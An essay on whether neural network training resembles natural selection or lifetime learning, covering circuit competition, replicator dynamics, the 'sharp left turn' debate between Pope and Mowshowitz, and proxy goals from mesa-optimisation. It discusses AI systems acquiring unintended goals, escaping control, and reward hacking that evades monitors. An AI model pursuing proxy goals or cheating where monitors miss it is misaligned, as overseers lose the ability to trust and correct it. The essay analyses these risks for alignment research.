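Circuits, which are sets of parameters that together do a particular job, are a better candidate because a network contains many of them at once. The idea that training selects among circuits owes a lot to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019. According to the hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the accuracy of the whole network when researchers train them alone.

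A winning ticket in the original sense still has to be trained, so training does more than select a circuit that was there from the start. Researchers find the ticket by training the full network and then pruning away parts of it. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that good starting points exist, which doesn't imply that SGD keeps them and discards the rest.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked directly for competition by training small networks to do clock arithmetic. On a clock with 59 hours, for example, 50 + 20 = 11. A network can solve such problems by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. It can use 29 circles, which differ in how far apart they place consecutive numbers: one place on the first, two on the second, and so on. A network with random starting parameters contains a faint trace of every circle, but after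 training only three to five remain.

A circle's initial strength, which Ding and colleagues call its signal, helps to predict whether it will survive. They trained networks from ten sets of starting values, 50 times each, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a circle's initial signal and its survival rate. They also altered the signal of a single circle before training. The circle survived nearly every time when its signal was far stronger than the others', and rarely when it was far weaker. The second experiment was needed because Godfrey-Smith's definition requires differences between individuals to cause their success, and the correlation could have arisen in some other way.

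The pressure comes from weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without it, all the circles survived and the network failed to generalise. The survivors also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network couldn't do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

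Other researchers have found the same small number of winners in different settings. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it for networks that read the numbers one after another. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with an altered learning rule also relied on a few circles, and their output scores differed from those of ordinary networks about as much as two ordinary networks with different random starts differed from each other. So the outcome doesn't depend on one design or one rule. But these results all concern a single kind of arithmetic, where mathematicians can list every possible circle in advance, which nobody can do for the circuits of a language model.

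The circles vary, and the stronger ones tend to last, but no circle produces another. The network starts with traces of 29 circles and ends with a few, much like the beetle population after the disease has killed some of the beetles but before any survivor has bred.

An experiment by Ding and colleagues also suggests that circles don't reproduce. Two circles started out strong and all the others had almost no signal. The strongest always survived, but a circle that had started close to zero sometimes revived. The researchers first tried to describe the circles with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In those equations a species with no members stays at zero, because only existing members can produce new ones. A simpler, linear equation predicted the circles well, and it lets a circle grow from zero. Such growth is reasonable for something that the gradient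 builds directly, since it doesn't need existing members to produce it.

### Is growth in strength reproduction?

A circle's signal can double during training, and one might count this as leaving two offspring. Neuroscientists have argued about a similar question since 1987, when Gerald Edelman published his theory of neural Darwinism, in which groups of neurons that respond well to a stimulus gain stronger connections and other groups lose them. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought the analogy with natural selection was sound, but Francis Crick, who was by then working on the brain, could find no worthwhile analogy.

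Fernando and colleagues think the two meant different things by "selection". Edelman's theory fits the Price equation, which doesn't require reproduction; George Price illustrated selection with beakers holding different amounts of liquid. But the biologist John Maynard Smith required a unit of evolution to multiply and to produce offspring that resemble it, with occasional variation. Fire multiplies but has no heredity, so it can't accumulate adaptations. Groups of neurons don't multiply, so Edelman's theory fails Maynard Smith's test. Fernando and colleagues therefore call such theories "selectionist but not truly Darwinian".

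The neuroscientist Paul Adams has proposed that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, replicates when it gets stronger. Fernando and colleagues object that in evolution the two copies normally separate. Separation matters because it lets the copies change independently. If a useful gene has two copies, one can mutate while the other goes on working. A synapse that has doubled in strength is still one synapse, so any change affects all of it.

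Copying makes a large difference when useful variants are rare, because it concentrates the search around whatever has already worked. By one estimate, a pool of random RNA molecules would need at least a billion members for an even chance of containing one that can do a particular simple job. In simulations, about 10,000 molecules and 100 generations of mutation and selection are typically enough to find a target.

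*Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008) applies the stricter standard to the brain and examines how one group of neurons might copy its pattern of connections to another. A neural network that did this during training would have a real population of circuits, but SGD has no such operation. It strengthens or weakens each circuit in place, and it doesn't need the search advantages of copying because the gradient already gives the direction for each update.

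### Sampled outputs and the replicator equation

In reinforcement learning, a network produces outputs, such as answers to a question, and a program or a person gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes the outputs with high rewards more likely. Under one training rule, the probabilities of the outputs change exactly as the shares of different types change in an evolving population.

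Suppose a network can produce three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only C earns a reward, which is 1, so the average reward is 0.2. Behind each probability is a score s, and the network turns scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. An output's probability therefore rises if its score rises faster than average:

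dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ × (speed of sᵢ − average speed)

The average gives each score a weight equal to its output's probability.

Ordinary gradient ascent moves each score at a speed equal to the slope of the average reward, which works out as pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is the output's reward and r̄ is the average. The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the scores change. To do this, it multiplies the slopes by the inverse of a table that describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each score. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the derivation. The factors of pᵢ cancel, and each score simply moves at a speed equal to its reward. Putting this into the formula above gives

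dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, with reward in place of fitness. The table compares the two rules, with a learning rate of 1 for both.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed of score, natural gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in probability, natural gradient | −0.100 | −0.060 | +0.160 |
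| Speed of score, ordinary gradient | −0.100 | −0.060 | +0.160 |
| Change in probability, ordinary gradient | −0.032 | −0.007 | +0.039 |

The same three numbers appear in the fourth and fifth rows. The ordinary gradient contains the replicator formula but applies it to the scores, and the softmax then distorts the result. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* calls this a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

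A higher learning rate would make C grow as fast under the ordinary gradient as under the replicator equation, but it wouldn't remove the distortion. A and B earn the same reward, so under the replicator equation both shrink at a rate of 20% and their ratio stays the same, as it would for two types of beetle with equal numbers of offspring. Under the ordinary gradient, A shrinks at a rate of 6.4% and B at 2.4%.

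The distortion is greatest for rare outputs. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, and the one that earns the reward has a probability of 0.001. Its probability grows at a rate of about 100% under the replicator equation, but only about 0.2% under the ordinary gradient. In a beetle population, a variant with twice as many offspring as the others doubles its numbers in a generation, however rare it is. One can write the ordinary gradient as a replicator equation only by giving each output a fitness of pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which depends on how common the output already is.

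The natural gradient also matches biology when taken in separate steps. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each step multiplies an output's probability by e raised to the power of the learning rate times the output's value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a learning rate of 0.69, this factor is 2 for C and 1 for the others. The ratio 50:30:20 becomes 50:30:40, as if each A and each B left one offspring and each C left two. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the same equation for an idealised form of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, in the limit of continuous time.

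These results assume that training can adjust each output's score separately. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) makes this assumption when it proves the match with the standard discrete-time replicator equation. In a real network, all the outputs share parameters, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of similar answers, including some the network has never produced.

Even where the replicator equation holds exactly, it isn't clear that anything reproduces. Fernando and colleagues report that reward-based learning in the brain can also follow the equation, but they deny that this is enough for evolution. "It is molecules and organisms that can evolve, not population counts thereof," they write. A network that stores probabilities has the equivalent of these counts, rather than a population that could evolve.

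An advocate of selection could reasonably reply that if the network writes four answers to a question, they are four different pieces of text and not just counts, and the next batch will contain more of the kind that did well. But the outputs in the second batch have no parents in the first. In the example above, there is a 41% chance that none of four samples is C. The next batch may still contain C, because the network computes each output from its parameters and doesn't copy an earlier one. A population of beetles that had lost all its green members could produce a green one only by a fresh mutation.

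### Paradigm and marginal cases

Godfrey-Smith later treated Darwinian selection as a matter of degree. According to a review of his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a Darwinian population is a collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection. These populations range from paradigm cases to marginal ones. To tell them apart, Godfrey-Smith places them in an imaginary space whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident.

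Boudry and Friederich, who use this framework to assess how whole AI systems might evolve, list several marginal cases. Most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation. Empires grow or shrink according to their strengths, but there is no clear moment at which one reproduces. The circles in Ding and colleagues' networks are like the empires. They differ from one another and gain or lose strength partly because of their own features, but they never reproduce.

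Sampled outputs are harder to classify. Their success depends heavily on their own features, since the reward is based on what they contain, and a successful output can recur exactly. But it is not clear that they compete over reproduction. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that such competition is a core feature of the paradigm cases. One output's probability can rise only if another's falls, but this is true of shares in general. In the first beetle example, the brown beetles' share fell even though they had as many offspring as before. Sampled outputs are marginal cases at best, because they have no line of descent and do not clearly compete over reproduction.

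The successive versions of one network aren't even a marginal case of a Darwinian population, because a single thing has no variation for selection to act on. The neighbouring networks are never built, so they aren't a collection of particular things. Under the strict definition, therefore, neither SGD nor gradient-based reinforcement learning is Darwinian selection.

### Accounts that count learning as selection

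Some psychologists and philosophers have long used a broader definition of selection. In Edward Thorndike's experiments, cats pressed a bar or slid a latch to escape from a box and reach a piece of fish. They took less and less time to get out, and Thorndike concluded that success had automatically strengthened the response. B. F. Skinner later compared this process to natural selection acting on mutations, claiming that "accidental variations in behavior are selected by their reinforcing consequences" (quoted in Wasserman 2025, *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*).

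A cat's actions don't have offspring, so a definition of selection that includes them needs a substitute for reproduction. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* uses recurrence. It treats an animal's behaviour as a population of actions, and learning changes how often each kind occurs. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, keep the word "replication" but apply it to learned behaviour as well as to genes and antibodies. Their definition requires repeated cycles in which replication alternates with interaction with the environment, so that the interaction affects which variants get passed on.

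Reinforcement learning fits this pattern well. The network produces varied outputs, something outside the network responds to them, and the response changes how often each kind of output occurs in the next round. Anyone who agrees with Hull and colleagues that a cat in a box is undergoing selection has little reason to exclude a language model that learns from rewards. However, the behaviour undergoes selection, not the network, and the behaviour's "fitness" is the reward, which the designers choose.

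In pre-training, by contrast, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, the training text supplies the word that came next, and the gradient raises the probability of that word. The network doesn't have to try out a word and wait for the consequences. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, makes a similar distinction in animal learning. Pavlov's dogs didn't need trial and error to learn that a bell predicted food, but an animal does need it to learn which actions bring rewards, because it has to act before it can register the results.

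The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Godfrey-Smith discusses there, takes the broadest view, that any process of adaptive improvement must ultimately work by generating variants and testing them. Pre-training looks like a counterexample, since it improves a network enormously without testing any variants. One could save Dennett's claim by counting every downhill step as a test that the other directions failed, but then Hull's rolling ball would also count as selection. So on a broad definition that still excludes the ball, reinforcement learning is a kind of selection and pre-training isn't.

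## Is training more like evolution or like learning within one lifetime?

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each brain then learns for a few decades. People can therefore compare AI training with either process. The choice matters because those who choose evolution sometimes infer that AI will advance as suddenly as humans did.

### Two comparisons

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. In-context learning is when a model picks up a fact or skill from its prompt (the text a user gives it) while its parameters stay the same. Buckman's main reason is that training looks unlike how people learn. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and training it on a new skill can ruin an old one. A person can learn from a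 handful of examples, and so can a trained model if the examples are in its prompt.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares training to learning in a single brain. In this analogy, the code that engineers write corresponds to the genome, and the engineers correspond to evolution.

| Biology | Buckman's counterpart | Byrnes's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
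| Evolution | Gradient descent | Engineers |
| Genome | Trained parameters | Code for training and running the network |
| Learning in one lifetime | Learning from the prompt | Training |
| Adult | Model that has read its prompt | Trained model |

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) also favours the comparison with a brain. SGD changes the parameters that produce a network's answers, much as experience changes the connections in a brain. Evolution changes a genome, which builds a brain that still has to learn. The human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or more than 30,000 per letter, so the genome can't specify them one by one. In *AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Patel infers that evolution gave us a way of finding knowledge rather than the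 knowledge itself.

Buckman admits that size is a weak point in the analogy with evolution. Kimi K3 has roughly 900 times as many parameters as the human genome has letters, and a language model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn baby.

Karpathy takes a position in between and calls pre-training "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of being born, so evolution must have supplied much of that ability. Pre-training similarly gives a model a starting point for later learning. But he thinks pre-training both fills the network with facts and, separately, builds circuits that can learn from a prompt. Only the circuits resemble what Patel thinks evolution provided.

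Patel also compares how much storage each kind of learning uses. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters can store only about 0.07 bits per training token. When the trained model processes a prompt, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, roughly 35 million times as much. This fits Buckman's picture of a slow process followed by a fast one. However, these figures measure storage, and a model may use a lot of storage without learning much.

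Byrnes's 2021 argument was partly a forecast that engineers would design the learning algorithm of a generally intelligent AI themselves, rather than find it through automated search. Automated search is a good way to find programs that are complicated but need little computation, such as image classifiers, whereas a learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles and may run for weeks on a supercomputer. Byrnes also thought that a generally intelligent AI would probably need to keep updating its parameters while it worked on a problem.

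This has turned out to be half right. Engineers designed gradient descent, which then produced in-context learning without anyone designing it. Current models also solve very hard problems with fixed parameters by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. Byrnes's comparison still describes how a language model gets its parameters, and Buckman's describes what the model does afterwards better than Byrnes expected.

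### An experiment with two levels

In biology, evolution slowly adjusts the starting point for the faster process of learning within a lifetime. Ordinary SGD lacks the slower process, but a 2026 eLife preprint describes an experiment that added it to a population of small networks. Each network learned a task by gradient descent, and its score afterwards determined its chance of becoming a parent. The offspring received mutated copies of their parent's parameters from before training, so they could not inherit what it had learned.

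In one task, a network had to balance a pole on a moving platform. A genetic algorithm alone and gradient descent alone both produced networks that kept the pole up for the maximum of 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations of the two-level process, the evolved networks lasted about 5 steps when tested before any learning, compared with about 7 for untrained networks. Yet across thousands of random situations, the evolved networks made the same choice of left or right as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

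In another task, networks learned which attributes go with which items, for example that a canary can sing. Over 4,000 generations, the evolved networks' starting performance stayed flat or got worse. But when the researchers then trained these networks by gradient descent, the networks reached the target in 148 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history. The researchers attribute this to selection for the ability to learn, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

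Mutation alone may explain some of the improvement. The parameters started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If nothing opposed it, this noise would spread the parameters to a standard deviation of about 0.6 after 4,000 generations, and networks of this type often learn faster when they start with larger parameters. The comparison with networks that never evolved doesn't separate this effect from selection.

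The experiment still shows how the two kinds of process can differ. SGD lowers the current loss, whether or not this makes later learning easier. A two-level process can produce something that performs very badly at first and then learns quickly, as human babies do.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that some AI will eventually do well in situations far outside its training and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares expects the AI's good behaviour not to extend as far as its abilities. A "sharp left turn" is a leap in capability combined with this failure of alignment, so rapid progress alone doesn't count as one.

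The main analogy is with human history. Humans went to the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering, and with machines they can fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry far more cargo. They also use contraception, even though natural selection shaped their ancestors to leave descendants. If training resembles evolution, a network might similarly develop abilities that training did not select for, or act against its training objective.

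Soares also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the analogy between training and evolution. He argues that accurate reasoning is useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of training push an AI towards it, but nothing comparable pushes the AI's goals towards the ones its designers intended.

### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Pope thinks the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. The argument has four steps:

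1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they have learned dies with them. Only small changes in the species' genes carry over.
2. Humans pass some of their learning to the next generation through culture.
3. Brains learn much faster than genes change, so progress sped up enormously once learning could accumulate.
4. SGD builds each update on all the previous ones in the same run, so it has no comparable stock of wasted learning to release.

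Pope estimates the speed-up by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

These inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats one update to one brain as equal to one generation of genetic change. Pope considers this conservative, since brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does. The estimate leaves a large margin for error, because culture would slow to the pace of genes only if it preserved about one billionth of what people learn.

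In this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the leap came from saving what they learned. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a network to suddenly outpace SGD just because it has become intelligent enough.

Developers start many large models from random parameters, which somewhat resembles the death of the earlier model. Pope replies that reusing the old work would gain little because each leading model uses so much more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used a ninth as much as the newest one. If each used only 1.5 times as much, the earlier ones would have used twice as much as the newest, but even then, reusing all of their work would only triple the total. Most of the knowledge also survives, since, as Patel points out, a new model can train on the same text as the old one or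 on the old one's outputs.

Pope says a developer could repeat the human leap by the same mechanism only by deliberately creating an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He likens this to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried milder two-level methods, one of which spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer. Later work removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

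### How much evidence is the human leap?

Pope thinks the human leap is almost no evidence about AI, because it was close to certain whether or not powerful optimisers generally produce sudden leaps. Suppose we start out 20% confident that they do, and that if they do, the human leap was certain to happen. If the leap otherwise had only a 10% chance, learning that it happened should raise our confidence to 71%. But if the loss of learning at death made the leap 95% likely anyway, our confidence should rise only to 21%.

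Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that human history should worry us at least a little about AI, because we would surely find it reassuring if civilisation had instead developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness.

This reasoning is valid, but how much to worry depends on how likely the reassuring observation was. If it had almost no chance of occurring, its absence should make very little difference. In the comments on Mowshowitz's response, Pope says that the imagined history is close to impossible. Mowshowitz replies that he finds it easy enough to imagine, but this is a weak reply because people can imagine many things that couldn't happen.

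Mowshowitz also objects to Pope's list of conditions. He argues that a dangerous inner learner needn't be created deliberately, and that it could escape control without billions of times more optimisation. Pope answers that the list covers only a leap with the same cause as the human one, and that AI could go wrong in other ways. That answer is fair, but it means his argument removes only one reason to expect a sharp left turn and doesn't show that AI won't take one.

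### Did humans leap because they began to save what they learned?

Pope's whole case depends on his explanation of the human leap being right. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply from 2023, disputes that explanation because animals already pass on plenty without genes. Young animals imitate their parents and inherit microbes from them, and young beavers live behind dams that earlier beavers built. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it watches another do the same. If passing on learning had a huge benefit, it would be odd for evolution to have left it unused for millions of years when so many of the mechanisms for imitation were in place.

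The reply suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process. Once people passed on ideas faster than they forgot them, ideas could vary, spread and improve across many brains at once. Fire, language and trade may have resulted from this process. On this view, the important step would have been starting the process, and the capacity to transmit information might have existed long before.

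Suppose reciting one particular string of 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, cast a spell that raised an animal's fitness by 50%. Animals might have more than enough capacity to teach the string to their young, but they would gain nothing until one of them stumbled on it, and then progress would jump. If human history was more like this, AI systems could also advance suddenly by finding some equivalent of language, even though SGD wastes nothing.

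Pope answers that animals already pass on as much learned information as their channels can carry. A chimpanzee can learn from its mother how to crack nuts, but its offspring will learn about as much from it as it learned from her, so each generation gets the same advantage beyond what its genes provide. Human culture has no such limit, so each generation can start further ahead than the last.

This describes the difference well, but it doesn't explain why only humans got past the ceiling. Animals may transmit little because their brains can't do more, because more teaching wouldn't be worth it, or because they lack something like grammar. The learning abilities of modern humans don't settle the matter either. Thousands of generations lived with culture and adapted to it, so these abilities could be a result of the leap as well as its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves,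 but this doesn't show that their wolf ancestors became domestic because they were unusually tame to begin with.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. Patel, who finds Pope's argument interesting, dates brains like ours to about 60,000 years ago and farming to about 10,000. The long delay is hard to explain if better brains caused the leap directly. It fits Pope's account if knowledge took that long to build up, but it would also fit if the right invention took that long to appear.

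So the 95% in the earlier calculation is too high, and the human leap remains some evidence that a learning system can jump ahead unexpectedly. It isn't clear evidence about SGD, though, because in each of these stories the jump happened among many communicating people who had already learned a great deal, not in the process that built their brains.

### Reasoning models, memory and AI-run research

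When Pope wrote in 2023, a typical chatbot answered at once and did not retain the conversation after it ended. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write out long reasoning before answering. Training one on a problem looks like a lifetime of learning followed by one small step of evolution. The model may write tens of thousands of tokens before a program checks its answer and the parameters change slightly. It then starts another problem without the text it has just written.

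The resemblance is incomplete because the update makes the particular words that led to a correct answer more likely. Some of what the model worked out therefore goes straight into its parameters, whereas nothing an animal works out is written into its genes. The model also keeps all its earlier training when it begins the next problem, while a baby has to start again. The imbalance between the two levels is much smaller too, since even 50,000 tokens of working per update is far fewer than 1.2 billion brain updates per generation. Reasoning models therefore have two levels, but without the enormous waste that Pope thinks caused the human leap.

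Memory is a bigger problem for Pope's argument. A network keeps what it learns through SGD, but once training ends and its parameters are fixed, it normally loses whatever it learns in a conversation. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then asking about it in a new chat. In Buckman's comparison, each conversation is a lifetime, and almost everything the model learns in it is lost when it ends.

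In the 2025 interview, Karpathy said that language models had no real equivalent of culture. The simplest version would be a large scratchpad that a model edits for itself, and a model could also write a book for other models. Agents that keep notes between sessions now have a modest form of this. These agents could set off the kind of acceleration that Pope describes if models currently lose a lot of useful things they learn while being used. How much they lose is unclear. Developers can already recover some of it by training the next model on records of past work, and many conversations contain nothing new.

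Notes also have to be good, because an agent that saves its mistakes along with its discoveries might get worse. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI but thinks Pope pays too much attention to how people transmit ideas. Progress also requires someone to repeatedly weed out the bad ideas and build on the good ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

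In January 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model could do all of this to a significant degree, and noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since helped to prove many, so that evidence of a gap is gone. But success in mathematics is weaker evidence about the fields Byrnes was worried about, such as military strategy and moral philosophy. Those fields have nothing like the computer programs that can check mathematical proofs, so people rely on a sense of which ideas fit together.

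Byrnes also shows that something like a sharp left turn can happen without evolution. In his story, a designer called Ev gives humans a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, leaves them alone for 100,000 years, and comes back to find video games and hormonal birth control. Ev corresponds to the programmers, and human learning corresponds to AI training, so the story fits the comparison between training and learning in the brain. Ev is still surprised, because the humans kept inventing options that Ev had never considered. AI developers can supervise their AIs, however, which Ev didn't do. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important but isn't confident that people will keep up with what their AIs discover.

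Some researchers want to remove the split between training and use. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. If these agents update their parameters as they work, a brain will be a far better comparison for them than evolution.

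AI-run AI research affects the top row of the table. If engineers play the role of evolution, then so does an AI that designs the next training run. Early humans could not redesign their own brains, and Pope observes that their brain structure changed very little while culture developed rapidly. Pope accepts that AI-run research could cause very fast progress, especially once AI contributes more than people do, but expects a smaller jump than the one culture produced.

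Pope also expects safety methods to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Pope lists eight methods for aligning AI and eleven recent advances in capability, and doubts that any of the methods would clash catastrophically with any of the advances. Mowshowitz replies that the methods all worked at roughly the same level of capability, and the fear is that they will fail at a much higher one. Mowshowitz also thinks AI research by AI is quite similar to culture, since people have always looked for better ways to teach one another. He expects it to speed up progress by orders of magnitude, even if AI takes over the work one role at a time. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so people can now measure the speed-up directly, without deciding whether training is more like evolution or more like learning within one lifetime.

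## Does gradient training share evolution's tendency to produce proxy goals?

Contraception is one of the examples in Soares's account of the sharp left turn. It also supports the claim that training may give a network a proxy goal, which doesn't depend on any sudden leap. A proxy goal is something the network pursues because it was correlated with success in training, although it was not the training target.

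### The argument from inclusive fitness

An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, its success in passing on copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive fitness.
2. The humans it produced want other things, such as sweetness and sex. Pursuing these raised fitness in the conditions where their ancestors lived.
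3. Conditions changed, and people kept pursuing the same things where they no longer raise fitness.
4. Training also shapes a network by how well it performs under particular conditions, so it may also instil goals other than its target.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used this comparison long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed the idea into a technical framework in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. The process that trained it is the base optimiser. In biology, evolution is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers.

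A designed object needn't have goals of its own. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so, and a network that only classifies images may not search either. The argument about proxy goals therefore applies only to networks that pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the analogy with evolution to survive close scrutiny. They offered it as an illustration and, "to some extent, an existence proof".

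Yudkowsky and Soares rely more heavily on the analogy with evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them into a large one. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* draws the parallel with training, where developers can't directly give an AI a desire to be helpful and have to use external measures, such as whether people approve of its outputs.

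### What the argument requires

The argument for proxy goals requires a process that evaluates behaviour in one setting, several possible inner causes of that behaviour, and a later change of setting. It doesn't require reproduction. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book's premise as covering both natural selection and training on data. In his paraphrase, knowing that either process produced a mind tells you little about what that mind will want in other contexts.

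Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent trained to find doors in a maze. Every door is red during training, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically and earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the first agent goes to the doors and the second goes to the red objects.

A model with two parameters is enough to show that SGD can learn the wrong feature. Suppose the model predicts the reward for reaching an object as ad + br, where a and b are the parameters. The input d is 1 for a door and 0 otherwise, and r is 2 for a red object and 0 otherwise, so colour is the stronger signal. In training, every object with a nonzero input is a red door with a reward of 1.

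Both parameters start at zero. The slope for b is always twice the slope for a, so b grows twice as fast. Training stops when a + 2b = 1, which gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.4.

| Object | Correct reward | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red door | 1 | 1.0 |
| Blue door | 1 | 0.2 |
| Red object that is not a door | 0 | 0.8 |

A robot that used these predictions to choose where to go would go to the red object rather than the blue door. The correct solution, with a = 1 and b = 0, also has zero loss on the training data, but nothing in the data favours it. SGD converges to the mixture because colour is easier to use.

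More informative training data may not help if training evaluates only an agent's outputs. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp is on. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent that wants to press the button presses it just as often as one that wants light, so both get the same reward.

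Proxies may also have advantages over the real target. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a proxy saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning. A proxy may also be useful earlier in training, because an agent can pursue it without first learning how it relates to the real target.

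However, one cause of human proxy goals may not apply to language models. Early humans couldn't learn about DNA from their senses, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn idea of what genes were. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it doesn't face this obstacle to learning the intended goal, though it may not adopt that goal.

### Designers can intervene

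The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like a breeder's work than like natural selection in the wild. Natural selection had no plan for humans and did not correct them when they invented contraception. A farmer who breeds calm bulls can take them to a noisy market, see which ones panic, and stop breeding from those. AI developers can similarly test a model under new conditions and add those conditions to its training.

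This objection weakens the argument because developers can partly avoid the change of setting. But they can correct only the failures they notice and prepare the model only for situations they think of. Corrections can also backfire. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. A breeder has the same difficulty with an animal that is calm only when someone is watching. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them.

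### Gradients carry more information

Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters for each batch of text, whereas natural selection adds only a few bits of information per generation to a genome that holds about 750 megabytes. One might therefore expect gradient descent to instil the intended goal more accurately.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion in their book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They argue that our ancestors needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. Natural selection had few genes to work with, so it arrived at a simple solution, making some people actually care about honesty. They say gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model, so it can produce friendly conversation without making the model friendly.

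Neither conclusion is secure. In the red-door example, the gradient was exact at every step, but it couldn't distinguish between features that always occurred together. Extra information helps only if the training data separate the possible causes. SGD also won't necessarily find a complicated imitation of friendliness first just because there is room for one. The book's supplement itself says that gradient descent retains some preference for simpler solutions.

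### Does the analogy predict anything else?

The commenter 1a3orn complains that the analogy seems to predict only doom, an objection that is more damaging to claims about probability. Natural selection doesn't explain why one variant of Adam works better than another. By contrast, studies of the brain inspired convolutional networks, which greatly improved image recognition. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character called Simplicia asks why anyone would judge alignment intractable by analogy with evolution when the problem seems to require detailed knowledge of how AI works.

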